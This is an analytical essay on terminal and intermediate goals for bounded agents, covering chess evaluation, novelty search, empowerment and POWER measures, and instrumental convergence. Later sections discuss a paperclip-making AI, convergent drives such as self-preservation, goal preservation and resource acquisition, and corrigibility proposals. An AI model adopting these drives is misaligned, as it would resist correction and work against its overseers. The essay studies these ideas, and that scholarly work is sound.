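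Someone might reply that her fear of injury was the real standard all along, and Dewey partly concedes this. He accepts that deliberation always stops at something the person simply values, but adds that she can question that value on another occasion. A mountain rescuer, for example, may decide that avoiding injury matters less than she used to think.

This answers the regress argument for one permanent goal. Each decision needs something that the agent doesn't question at the time, but this can differ between decisions. Dewey's account still relies on likes and dislikes, though. In his account, a person tests a judgement about what to value by acting on it and seeing whether they value the results, so an agent with no preferences couldn't apply this test. A bounded agent can therefore do without a single fixed end, but it still needs to prefer some results to others.

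Dewey thought that fixed ends also do harm, because people who concentrate on one end stop noticing the other effects of their actions. He compared this to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it is larger than the mountain behind it. An executive who cares only about closing a deal, for example, may never consider the deal's other effects. This is a danger for an agent with limited attention, but a badly chosen end-in-view can narrow its attention just as much.

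### Adopting a goal in order to have one

Dewey treats ends as provisional, whereas Schmidtz accepts that people pursue some things for their own sake and asks how they could have chosen those things rationally. His main example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on surgery, trains for it, and comes to care about it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of finding a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve such an end by coming to have other ends.

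Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing a goal can differ from her later reason for pursuing it, so she need not be a surgeon only as a means to having a career. If she had become a surgeon purely for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But she can care about surgery without still wanting to settle on a career, since that wish ended when she fulfilled it.

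Schmidtz also uses his own writing as an example. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it doesn't follow that he would stop wanting to write when he retired. Whether the two motives separate in a given person is a question for psychology, and he offers these cases to show that they can.

He then tries to show that no goal in the chain has to remain unjustified:

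1. People start with a biological drive to survive.
2. Having something to live for strengthens the will to survive, so they have reason to find it.
3. They find it by adopting particular goals, such as a career or a family, which they come to pursue for their own sake.
4. Survival is now also a means to those goals, so they have a reason for the drive they started with.

The result is circular, but Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each link is a claim about the world that could be false. He compares the original drive to a launching pad, which a rocket needs to take off but then leaves behind.

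The circle weakens the premise that every chain of reasons must end in something the agent takes as given. It doesn't count against terminal goals, since Kate has one by the end. It also gives little guidance about which goals to adopt, because many different careers would complete the circle equally well, and so might some poor choices. Schmidtz discusses a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing his ability to care about anything else. Chess gives him something to live for, but perhaps less than he could have had.

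Schmidtz accepts that there is no general procedure for comparing such goals. He suggests looking for ones that suit a person's talents and are demanding without being overwhelming. When no option stands out and waiting longer would mean losing too much, it is rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car eventually buys one without being sure it is the best. This resembles Simon's satisficing applied to terminal goals. A bounded agent may therefore start without a definite terminal goal and adopt one later, much as it fills in a partial plan.

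### Losing chess

In losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. Players must capture whenever they can, and the king can be captured like any other piece. The board and moves are otherwise almost the same as in normal chess, so the game tests whether anyone can recognise an advantage without knowing the goal.

In losing chess, players must capture when they can, and they try to lose all their pieces. If White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black can push a pawn to a square where White's bishop has to take it. The bishop must then take a second pawn unless Black prevents this or offers it another capture. Shannon's evaluation function gives White a point for each pawn, so a program that used it would rate White's position as improving, even though Black is the one making progress.

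Reversing the signs in an ordinary chess evaluation would be a start for losing chess, but it isn't enough. Suppose each player has only a bishop left, one on the light squares and the other on the dark squares. Each player needs to lose just that bishop to win, but neither bishop can ever capture the other, so the game is a draw. A good evaluation for either game has to be learned from how that game ends.

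An evaluation function therefore carries information about the terminal goal even if the goal does not appear in it. Two programs could use the same search and the same rules for moving pieces, yet one could play to give checkmate and the other to lose all its pieces, only because they score positions differently. Someone who claims to be building a general advantage without any final goal is probably relying on one in the same way, since having more pieces is an advantage only for reaching some endings of the game.

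However, an intermediate goal gives incomplete information about the terminal goal. A simple count of pieces works fairly well in ordinary chess, and it would work perfectly in a variant where the player with more material after sixty moves wins. Nobody could tell from the count alone which game it was designed for. When a player can sacrifice a queen to force checkmate, the two games' goals favor different moves, and following the count would lead to the wrong move in ordinary chess.

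### When the rules change

Suppose two people are twenty moves into an ordinary chess game when the organiser announces that captures are now compulsory and the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A player who understands the announcement can respond on her next move. She knows she was protecting her queen because it helped her towards checkmate, so she can look for a way to give it away.

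A network that only scores positions can't do this. Its scores still estimate who would have won under the old rules, so it continues to protect its pieces. Adding search helps a little, because if a programmer changes the part that recognises a finished game, the program will find any new win that is only a few moves away. But wherever the search stops before the game ends, the program will use the old scores, which will usually steer it away from the new wins. The network needs new training for the program to play well.

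Programmers could instead train one network on many variants and tell it each time which rules apply. It might then adapt at once, but only because it receives the goal as an input. Either way, the agent needs a representation of the goal that it can change separately from what it has learned about reaching that goal.

Knowing the goal isn't enough to play well. A beginner at losing chess knows the aim but still plays badly because she hasn't learned which positions lead to it. At first, a program trained on the game would beat her easily. But an explicit goal lets her start adapting before she has any experience.

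An explicit terminal goal also helps when it stays the same but the world changes. If the organiser announced instead that pawns can no longer become queens, checkmate would still win, but an extra pawn in the ending would lose most of its value. A player who remembers why she wanted the pawn could see this immediately.

Human habits have a similar weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey held that habits save attention and work reliably in stable surroundings, but may have unintended results when conditions change. He expected people to start deliberating when a habit runs into trouble. There is no such warning with the chess network, because its score rises as it captures pieces and the trouble appears only when it loses.

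Whether a bounded agent needs an explicit terminal goal depends largely on how much its circumstances vary. If they remain like those in which it learned, a good evaluation function may be all it needs. If the goal or the world can change faster than the agent can relearn, the agent should store the goal, though it doesn't need to consult the goal at every step.

### Searching for something new

Even an agent that knows its terminal goal may do better if it doesn't use that goal to guide its choices. *Novelty search*, a method for evolving programs, rewards them for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they come to success. Its designers tested it with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the exit, and a small neural network turned the readings into movements. The search kept a population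 of networks, selected those with the highest rewards, and altered and combined them to produce new ones.

In the ordinary version, a robot earned more reward the closer it finished to the exit. The maze was *deceptive* because it had dead ends that came close to the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit to find the route out.

In novelty search, a robot's reward was the average squared distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and those in an archive of earlier discoveries. If the three nearest robots had stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, the reward would be (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, compared with about 122 if they had stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away. Once many robots had stopped in the same dead end, another one gained little by stopping there.

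The designers ran each version 40 times on two mazes, along with a version that gave random rewards:

| Reward | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the version that rewarded closeness. On the harder one, rewarding closeness worked no better than rewarding robots at random. The designers also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Robots evolved by rewarding distance walked covered 2.88 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 4.04 metres for those evolved by rewarding novelty.

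The experiment compared two intermediate goals, so it doesn't show that goals in general are a hindrance. The terminal goal was to reach the exit. Closeness to the exit was only a positional advantage, and it misled the search in this maze, just as counting correct cubies misleads someone solving Rubik's Cube.

The search also still used the terminal goal to check whether each robot had reached the exit, since otherwise it could have produced a successful robot and continued searching. The designers relied on the goal in choosing the measure of novelty too, comparing robots by where they stopped because the task was to reach a particular place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in different places counted as the same, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

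Novelty search also depended on the maze's walls. When the designers opened up the harder maze so that robots could wander into empty space, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by stopping at a different spot outside. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. In a world with endless ways to be different, an agent that seeks novelty also needs to judge which differences matter. The designers warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then using an ordinary objective to refine it.

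### What it costs to keep a distant goal

If keeping track of a terminal goal took a lot of computation, a bounded agent might do better to want its intermediate goals for their own sake. Some people have argued that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than one that wants them as a means to something else. Yudkowsky replies to this argument in the Arbital article *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* (2017 or earlier).

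He imagines an AI system whose only terminal goal is to make paperclips. It needs matter to make them, so it explores space to find matter, builds probes to explore space, and so on down to laying rails for a cart of titanium and moving a lever. Each step has to succeed without spoiling later steps. An AI whose only terminal goal was to hoard matter would have to coordinate nearly all the same steps. Both would spend most of their effort designing probes and factories, and making paperclips at the end would hardly change that work.

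As a rough illustration, if the hoarder has a chain of 25 goals and checks every pair for conflicts, it makes 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 checks. The paperclip maker, with one more goal at the end of the chain, makes 325, or about 8% more. In practice both would skip most of the checks, because an agent laying the rails can usually ignore what the titanium is for. A helper that keeps everything it collects is worse than useless, even if it uses 5% less computation. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent should accept a complicated terminal goal even if it adds 5% to the computation.

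He adds that the best chess programs look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, taking into account everything they can detect. They don't consist of competing parts that each pursue a goal such as "protect the queen" whatever the consequences. This is broadly right, but bounded programs can contain something similar, such as the Leela network's bias toward safe moves.

The argument is convincing for agents that plan very well, which are the ones Yudkowsky has in mind. For weaker agents, the extra effort depends on how hard it is to tell whether a step serves the terminal goal. Paperclips are easy to count, but a city government that wants its residents to flourish may find it far harder to judge a new road by that goal than by traffic speed, and could spend much more than 5% of its effort trying. The 5% figure is also an assumption.

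If the argument is right, it also limits how much anyone can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. For a long time, the paperclip maker and the hoarder would do almost the same things. An observer who took the intentional stance could predict both by assuming that they wanted matter, and would see the difference only when one of them started using it up.

### An agent with only intermediate goals

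Some AI safety researchers have proposed building agents with no terminal goals, because they think intermediate goals are safer. Suppose someone wants to bake a cake and cares about nothing else. She doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if it melts while she is out buying cocoa, she can't bake the cake. An intermediate goal therefore comes with unstated limits, since pursuing it must not ruin whatever else the agent will need.

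More limits apply to a chef whose terminal goal is his restaurant's success. He doesn't know what later customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any dish might require. Other chefs share the kitchen, so he puts the eggs back where they expect to find them. He also has reason to leave some clean plates for them, whereas he might take them all if the cake were his terminal goal.

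The proposal is to build an agent whose goals are all intermediate, with no terminal goal. It would look after the things that most agents need, act predictably and let others see what it was doing. The proponents hope that this would make it *corrigible*, meaning that it would not resist people who wanted to correct it. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals need many of the same things. This is still a research plan. Nobody has yet specified exactly what limits an intermediate goal carries, and the proponents suggest working them out for simple problems first.

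The restaurant example doesn't support the last step well. The chef leaves plates for his colleagues because they all serve the same restaurant, and the proponents grant that he might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. Without the restaurant's success as a shared goal, he needs some other reason to care whether anyone has clean plates. Designers could build that concern into him, but it would then be a goal he pursues for its own sake, or something very like one.

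An agent with no terminal goal would also have trouble resolving conflicts. If two chefs both need the last clear counter, trying to stay out of each other's way doesn't settle who should have it. The restaurant's interest might settle it, for instance if one customer has waited longer. Without a terminal goal, the agent would need a learned evaluation or a rule from outside. It would also need somebody to give it tasks, since leaving things available for others is no reason to bake anything in particular. And it could help people it shouldn't, because burglars also need money, tools and working space.

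None of this shows that such an agent is impossible. It might follow its users' requests and treat everyone else's needs as limits on how it does so. That would be a useful assistant, but the terminal goals would belong to its users.

### Means that become ends

People often come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted as a means. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money. It is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought people could likewise first value virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from harm, and later value it for itself. He held that happiness was still the only terminal goal, because virtue had become part of the person's happiness. This answer keeps his theory intact, but if anything a person comes to love counts as part of their happiness, then appealing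 to happiness gives little independent guidance about what to pursue.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport developed this into a general theory, which he called the *functional autonomy* of motives. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A former sailor may long for the sea, though he first became a sailor only to earn a living. A craftsman may take great care over his work even when careless work would pay just as well.

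A bounded agent can benefit from wanting an intermediate goal for its own sake. A craftsman who values careful work in itself doesn't have to work out each day whether it will be worthwhile. Wanting a thing for itself can even serve the original purpose better, as when someone who learns to enjoy broccoli eats more of it than someone who eats it for her health, to adapt an example from Schmidtz. The drawback is that the agent no longer drops the goal when it stops serving that purpose. A miser who first saved for his old age may reach it and still be unable to spend.

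If a person keeps doing something after the original reason for it has gone, the means may have become an end, or the person may be acting out of habit. A community may avoid a food for generations after forgetting why it started, and some of its members may have no view about the food at all. Blocking the usual behaviour helps to distinguish an end from a habit. A craftsman who sets up a workshop in his garage after retiring was pursuing the craft, whereas one who was only following a routine is more likely to find another routine.

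Some people conclude that the distinction between terminal and intermediate goals is confused. They compare goals to genes. A gene that evolved early is hard to replace because many later genes depend on it, but it isn't their purpose. Similarly, a person's early values give rise to strategies, which become values and give rise to further strategies. On this view, it is enough to describe which goals can override which and which are easiest to replace.

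That may well be a better description of how people's goals develop, but some cases still seem to need the distinction. People like the taste of chocolate even when they know it is bad for them and would rather not want it. The liking serves no further goal, and it persists after they discover that it is useless.

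## What strategic capacity is and how it can be measured

Strategic capacity is an agent's general ability to bring about whatever it turns out to want. The traveller in the mountains was building this capacity when she went back to the village for a map. To judge whether the detour was worth half a day, she would need a way to measure it, which is hard because it has several parts that don't always grow together.

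### Resources, options, knowledge and skill

*Resources* are things an agent can spend or use, such as money and tools. *Open options* are the outcomes it can still reach. *Knowledge* includes knowing which actions lead to which outcomes. *Skill at planning* is the ability to use all of these to find a good course of action once the agent has a goal.

An agent often gains one of these by giving up another. The traveller gains knowledge but has less money after buying her map. Someone who locks savings away for twenty years at a high rate of interest gains resources but loses options. An engineer who learns a firm's trade secrets may have to promise not to work for its rivals, which leaves her fewer options. A manager who hires an assistant to do all the planning has more time, but may become worse at planning. In a comment on tailcalled's *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence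 possible* (2022), Jacob Cannell gives the example of someone who spends some of their wealth on friendships, which can later bring support and business opportunities.

A single measure of capacity has to put these gains and losses on one scale. The two best-known formal measures do this by rating the agent on what it could achieve with everything it has.

### Mobility

A simple measure of a player's open options is *mobility*, the number of legal moves, which Shannon's chess program included in its score for a position. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes the discovery of mobility as a breakthrough in Othello strategy. An Othello player with few moves may have to make a harmful one, such as one that gives the opponent a corner.

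Mobility is easy to count, but the count gives all moves equal weight and covers only one move ahead. Klyubin and colleagues point out that outside board games, several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues' own measure, *empowerment*, counts distinguishable results instead of actions. They treat the agent's actions as a message sent through the world and back to its senses. The more its later observations could reveal about which actions it took, the more control the agent has.

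Let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. This depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence. Empowerment is the largest value that any pattern of choices could give:

E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(A).

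If every action has a predictable result, H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. Away from the walls, it can reach any of five squares with one action. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so it can reach only three.

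| Position | Squares after one action | Empowerment | Squares after two actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Unreliable actions lower the figure. A remote control with two buttons gives one bit of control over a lamp if it always works, about 0.53 bits if it does the opposite a tenth of the time, and none if it does the opposite half the time.

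*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reviews experiments with such grids. In a maze of 10 × 10 squares, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it started. Squares with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to all the others. An agent that looked only five steps ahead could therefore learn something about its position in the whole maze. This works only if the rest of the world resembles the part within the agent's horizon.

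Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. When the grid contained a box that the agent could push and see, empowerment was higher near the box, because the agent could create more arrangements that it could tell apart. When the agent could push the box but not see it, every square had the same empowerment.

The horizon n is hard to choose. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny room has as much empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in the maze, an agent could reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square would score 6.64 bits and the agent couldn't use the measure to choose between them. A long horizon also requires a lot of computation, because there are 5^n sequences of n actions.

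### POWER

Empowerment makes no reference to goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure that starts from them, which they call POWER. They represent a goal by a *reward function* R, which gives each state a number. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect for that goal if it started in state s and acted optimally, where γ is the discount factor. POWER averages over many possible goals:

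POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here E means the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into a weighted average reward per step.

Suppose the reward for being in each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Turner and colleagues calculate the POWER of three states that amount to the following rooms:

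| What the agent can do from its room | POWER | When γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only stay there | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Stay, or visit a second room but return after one step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Stay, or move to a second room and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The average of one such random number is 1/2, and the average of the larger of two is 2/3. In the second case, the agent can spend at most half its time in the second room, even if that room is much better. Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, is one bit in the second and third cases at any horizon, because the agent can always end in either of two rooms. POWER is higher in the third case than in the second because the agent can stay in the room it prefers.

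The result depends on the distribution of goals. If only the sealed room is rewarding, that room has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by considering every version of a distribution made by swapping rewards between states. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus some extra ones, it has more POWER than the other state in at least as many of these versions as it has less.

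A state with more POWER can still be a detour for most goals. A woman wants to move to whichever of three cities, A, B or C, she likes best. She can fly to a small airport with flights to A and B, or to a hub with flights to C and to the small airport. If she is patient, the hub has a POWER of 3/4, because she can reach all three cities from it, and the small airport has 2/3. But two times out of three she will prefer A or B, and then going through the hub will only delay her. Turner and colleagues prove this with a case that has the same figures.

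### Many outcomes that don't matter

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which high empowerment is useless. A person has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it. A robot can either unlock a board of seven switches and block the way to every goal, or freeze the switches and open the way to the goals.

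With the switches unlocked, the person can flip any one of them or none at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment in the version that counts whole histories. With the goals open, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and leave all four goals out of reach.

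POWER avoids this mistake only if the distribution of goals is suitable. If every state gets its own random reward, a patient person with the switches could choose the best of 2^7 = 128 patterns, which gives a POWER of about 0.99. Opening the way to the goals would give only 5/6, because the person could choose only among the four goals and the starting point. If only the four goals carry rewards, the switches have a POWER of 0 and open access to the goals has a POWER of 4/5. Anyone using POWER therefore has to decide beforehand which outcomes might matter.

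Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with *individual power*, a measure that Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed earlier in 2026. For each goal g on a list, C(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve it from state s if they tried. Individual power is

log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the listed goals. An exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, for example, one certain goal counts as much as four goals with a 50% chance each. Opening the way to all four goals gives log₂ 4 = 2, whereas the switches give minus infinity, the lowest possible score.

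The two measures also disagree in less contrived cases. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the measures ranked about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Agreement was more likely in these environments because every outcome was a possible goal for some agent.

### A resource the agent can't use

POWER assumes optimal play, so it can count options that a real agent would never find. Suppose there are two rooms. The left room has two unlocked doors, and the right room has one unlocked door and two with combination locks that the agent has no hope of opening by trial and error. Each door leads to a place where the agent can stay, but it can't stay in either room.

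By the standard formula, the right room has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, because an optimal agent would enter the correct combinations. Its empowerment is also higher, at 1.58 bits against 1. But for an agent that doesn't know the combinations, the right room offers one destination and is worth only 1/2. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. Some sequence of actions would pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say a buyer has the power to win.

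They therefore also define a version for bounded agents. Let pol be the agent's planner, which takes a goal and returns the best policy the agent knows for it. The new measure replaces the optimal value with the value of that policy:

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_pol(s, γ) − R(s)].

Before the agent has chosen a room, its POWER_pol is 1/2 if it knows nothing and acts at random. Once it has found the three unlocked doors, it can pick the best of three destinations, and its POWER_pol rises to 3/4. If it also learns the combinations, it can pick the best of five, and its POWER_pol rises to 5/6. The agent has not moved or acquired anything except knowledge, and the standard measure would have been 5/6 throughout.

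The same formula can measure improvements in planning skill. Adding search to Leela Chess Zero's network, for example, improved its planning but left its learned judgement unchanged. Standard POWER leaves out this part of strategic capacity because it assumes a perfect planner.

Individual power also uses the policy that the person would actually follow, or at least a model of it. For both measures, it is hard to find out what an agent would do for goals it has never had. A bounded agent would have to plan for every goal in the distribution to calculate its own POWER_pol exactly. That takes far more work than planning for one goal, so in practice the agent could only try a few.

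Empowerment has similar refinements. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective empowerment*, which uses the true effects of actions, from *subjective empowerment*, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent that doesn't know the combinations would not count the locked doors in its subjective empowerment. It would count them if it wrongly believed it knew the combinations, so high subjective empowerment may reflect overconfidence.

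Another approach is to measure how much influence the agent's actual behaviour has, called *effective empowerment*. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies this to an agent that had to log in to a shop's administration page. The estimate rose sharply when the agent entered valid login details and was low for invalid attempts. This suggests that someone could use the measure to notice an agent gaining access to a system, without first listing every way it might do so.

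### Options that others can close

Other agents can take options away, and how much this matters depends on what they know and want. Suppose the traveller reaches a crossroads where she can stay or take one of four roads, each to a village where she could settle. A gatekeeper controls the roads. With random rewards as before, the measures come out as follows:

| What the gatekeeper does | Empowerment | POWER |
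|---|---|---|
| Leaves every road open | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| Closes three roads at random | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Closes the three roads she would most like to take | 1 bit | 0.53 |

In the last two rows, she has two possible outcomes either way, so her empowerment is the same. But a gatekeeper who knows what she wants and opposes her leaves her barely better off than if she had no choice at all. (The last row extends the definition of POWER, which normally assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's goal.)

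Measuring an agent's strategic capacity when other agents are present requires predicting what the others will do. Chess players do this when they discount moves that the opponent can punish. A queen in the middle of the board may have more than twenty legal moves, but this is no advantage if the opponent can gain time by attacking the queen.

Agents can also reduce each other's options without meaning to. Salge and colleagues describe settings in which one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others in which all the agents end up with a lot of it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the computer-generated environments.

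### Agents driven by capacity alone

If these measures capture something useful, an agent with one of them as its only goal should behave sensibly. Researchers first tested this in small worlds like the maze. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) extended the tests to much larger worlds, including a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies.

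The method trains two policies. The first learns a set of distinct skills the agent can carry out from its current state, and a classifier predicts which skill the agent used from the results. If the classifier can reliably distinguish eight equally likely skills, the agent has at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment in that state. The second policy learns to reach states where estimated empowerment is high.

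In Crafter, Ji and colleagues' agent regularly completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, though it received no reward for them. The best earlier method that explored without outside rewards completed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also learned to dodge or kill enemies, since a dead agent has no control over anything. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables for shelter. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex items.

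In a simulated arena, a four-legged robot walked to the centre, where it had room to move in every direction. When Ji and colleagues counted only the robot's control over a ball, it walked to the ball instead. Two older methods did much worse. With both, the robot barely moved in the first task. With one of them, when the robot reached the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, where it could do less with it.

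The agents needed help deciding what was worth controlling. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory, because an agent that sought control over its health might learn to injure itself. In the arena, one version of the method learned tiny movements that the classifier could distinguish, which scored highly but weren't useful. Both are practical examples of the problem with the switches. The results are good evidence that pursuing capacity can produce useful behaviour, but only after someone has chosen which differences matter.

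Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a related aim, the *maximum occupancy principle*. Their agent tries to follow as wide a variety of future paths as possible, and it looks for food only so that it can keep moving. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* gives the quantity that the agent adds up over time, with later steps discounted:

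α × H(A | s) + β × H(S′ | s, a).

The first term is higher when actions are more varied, and the second is higher when results are less predictable. A room where dice determine what happens next would score well on the second term but add nothing to empowerment, because the agent can't control the dice.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares an empowerment agent with an occupancy agent in a world where they need food for energy. The empowerment agent always took the action with the highest score. The occupancy agent varied its behaviour while it had plenty of energy and became more single-minded when energy ran low.

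Some evidence suggests that people value capacity in a similar way. In Little Alchemy, players combine elements to discover new ones, which they can use in further combinations. According to *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), a model that maximises empowerment best predicts people's choices in this game. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

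Salge and colleagues warn that an agent driven only by empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with little empowerment. In chess, checkmate leaves the winner with no further moves, so a player who cared only about mobility would have a reason to avoid delivering it.

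## Whether strategic capacity should be a goal

Mobility would be a poor sole aim for a chess player, but keeping her pieces mobile is good play for most of the game. Whether pursuing capacity helps a bounded agent therefore depends on how the agent treats it. The agent could build capacity only when it sees no direct way to its goal, weigh capacity against its other goals at every step, or want capacity for its own sake. To choose among these, the agent needs to know how many goals the capacity would serve and what it would have to give up to build that capacity.

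### The case for improving the planner first

Kumar and Kokotajlo make the case for capacity in *P₂B*, whose title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent sees no obvious action, or sequence of actions, that would reach its goal.
2. It does see actions that would put its future self, or another planner with the same goal, in a better position to reach it.
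3. These actions are much the same for almost any goal.
4. So the agent should start by improving whatever will do the planning later.

Strategic capacity can increase when a planner gets better at planning, when it gains better options, or when there are more planners with the same goal. The increase may be tiny. In one example, someone walking through a building while reading a phone glances up to find the door. She then knows where the handle is and can plan how to grab it, which she couldn't do while reading.

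Kumar and Kokotajlo add that this kind of planning corrects itself. An agent with a poor map can plan to get a better one, and an agent that deliberates too slowly can look for shortcuts. An agent that never tried to improve its planning would keep its original faults.

The conclusion also needs the premise that building strategic capacity saves more time or resources than it uses. The traveller who goes back for a map loses half a day, so the detour is worthwhile if the map saves her two days of wandering, but not if it saves her two hours.

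### One goal behind the lists

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro listed several "drives" that he expected advanced AI systems to have whatever their designers wanted them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a similar list and called such goals *convergent*. Reaching a convergent goal would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations. Kumar and Kokotajlo derive both lists from the single aim of having more or better planning towards the agent's present goal:

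| Goal on the lists | How it serves planning |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Keeps an existing planner at work |
| Keeping the same terminal goal | Keeps that planner working towards this goal and not another |
| Protecting its measure of success from corruption | Does the same, since a planner with a false measure pursues something else |
| Better thinking, creativity, efficient use of resources | Makes the planner better |
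| Better technology | Makes the planner better or gives it better options |
| Acquiring resources | Lets the planner take more effective actions |

The claim is easy to derive because Kumar and Kokotajlo define "planner" and "better" so broadly. They accept that this makes it trivial, but offer it as a useful framework for questions about agency. However, such a broad claim leaves most practical decisions open, such as whether the traveller should choose a map or a pair of boots.

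Some items on the lists also have exceptions. Bostrom points out that an agent may have reason to change its own terminal goal. It may do better to delete part of the goal if that part takes a lot of memory to store and will hardly ever matter, especially if the agent has little memory. An agent might also adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

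A commenter on *P₂B* objected that resources are as basic as planning. Resources make future plans better, but better planning also lets an agent use resources that it couldn't use before. The objection seems right. Suppose an agent's output is its resources multiplied by its skill at planning. With 10 units of resources and 2 of skill, it produces 20. One more unit of skill would raise its output to 30, while one more unit of resources would raise it only to 22. If the amounts were reversed, adding resources would help more. The argument in *P₂B* still works if it concludes instead that an agent should improve whatever limits it most.

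Another commenter imagined an optimal policy stored as a table that lists the best action for every situation. Such an agent can't improve its planning, because it only looks up answers. Yet optimal policies tend to keep their options open and avoid destruction, so these goals can't all be ways of planning better. The reply was that *P₂B* counts anything that acts like a planner as a planner, so the table improves its "planning" whenever it selects an action that helps it later. This defends the claim by stretching the meaning of "planning". A simpler answer is that even a perfect planner benefits from resources and options, but only a bounded agent benefits from becoming a better planner.

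### Why different tasks share subtasks

To explain why the same preparations should help with so many goals, tailcalled starts from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which state that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. On an arithmetic test, for example, correct answers earn a high score if each one gains a point and a low score if each one loses a point. Averaged over every possible way of marking the test, knowing arithmetic gives no advantage.

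In practice people need correct sums far more often than wrong ones. tailcalled concludes that general intelligence is possible only because real tasks have many subtasks in common, and that instrumental convergence has the same source. If many plans need money, an agent that is good at earning money will be good at carrying them out. The same applies to methods of thinking. A program that can classify images in general is useful to far more people than one that can classify only a single image.

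One commenter offered a counterexample to the view that general intelligence depends on shared subtasks, arguing that it depends on a preference for simple hypotheses instead. Factoring large numbers and winning at Go seem to have no subtasks in common, and a program that only computes has no resources to acquire. A general method that prefers simple hypotheses would still do better at both tasks than one that picks programs at random.

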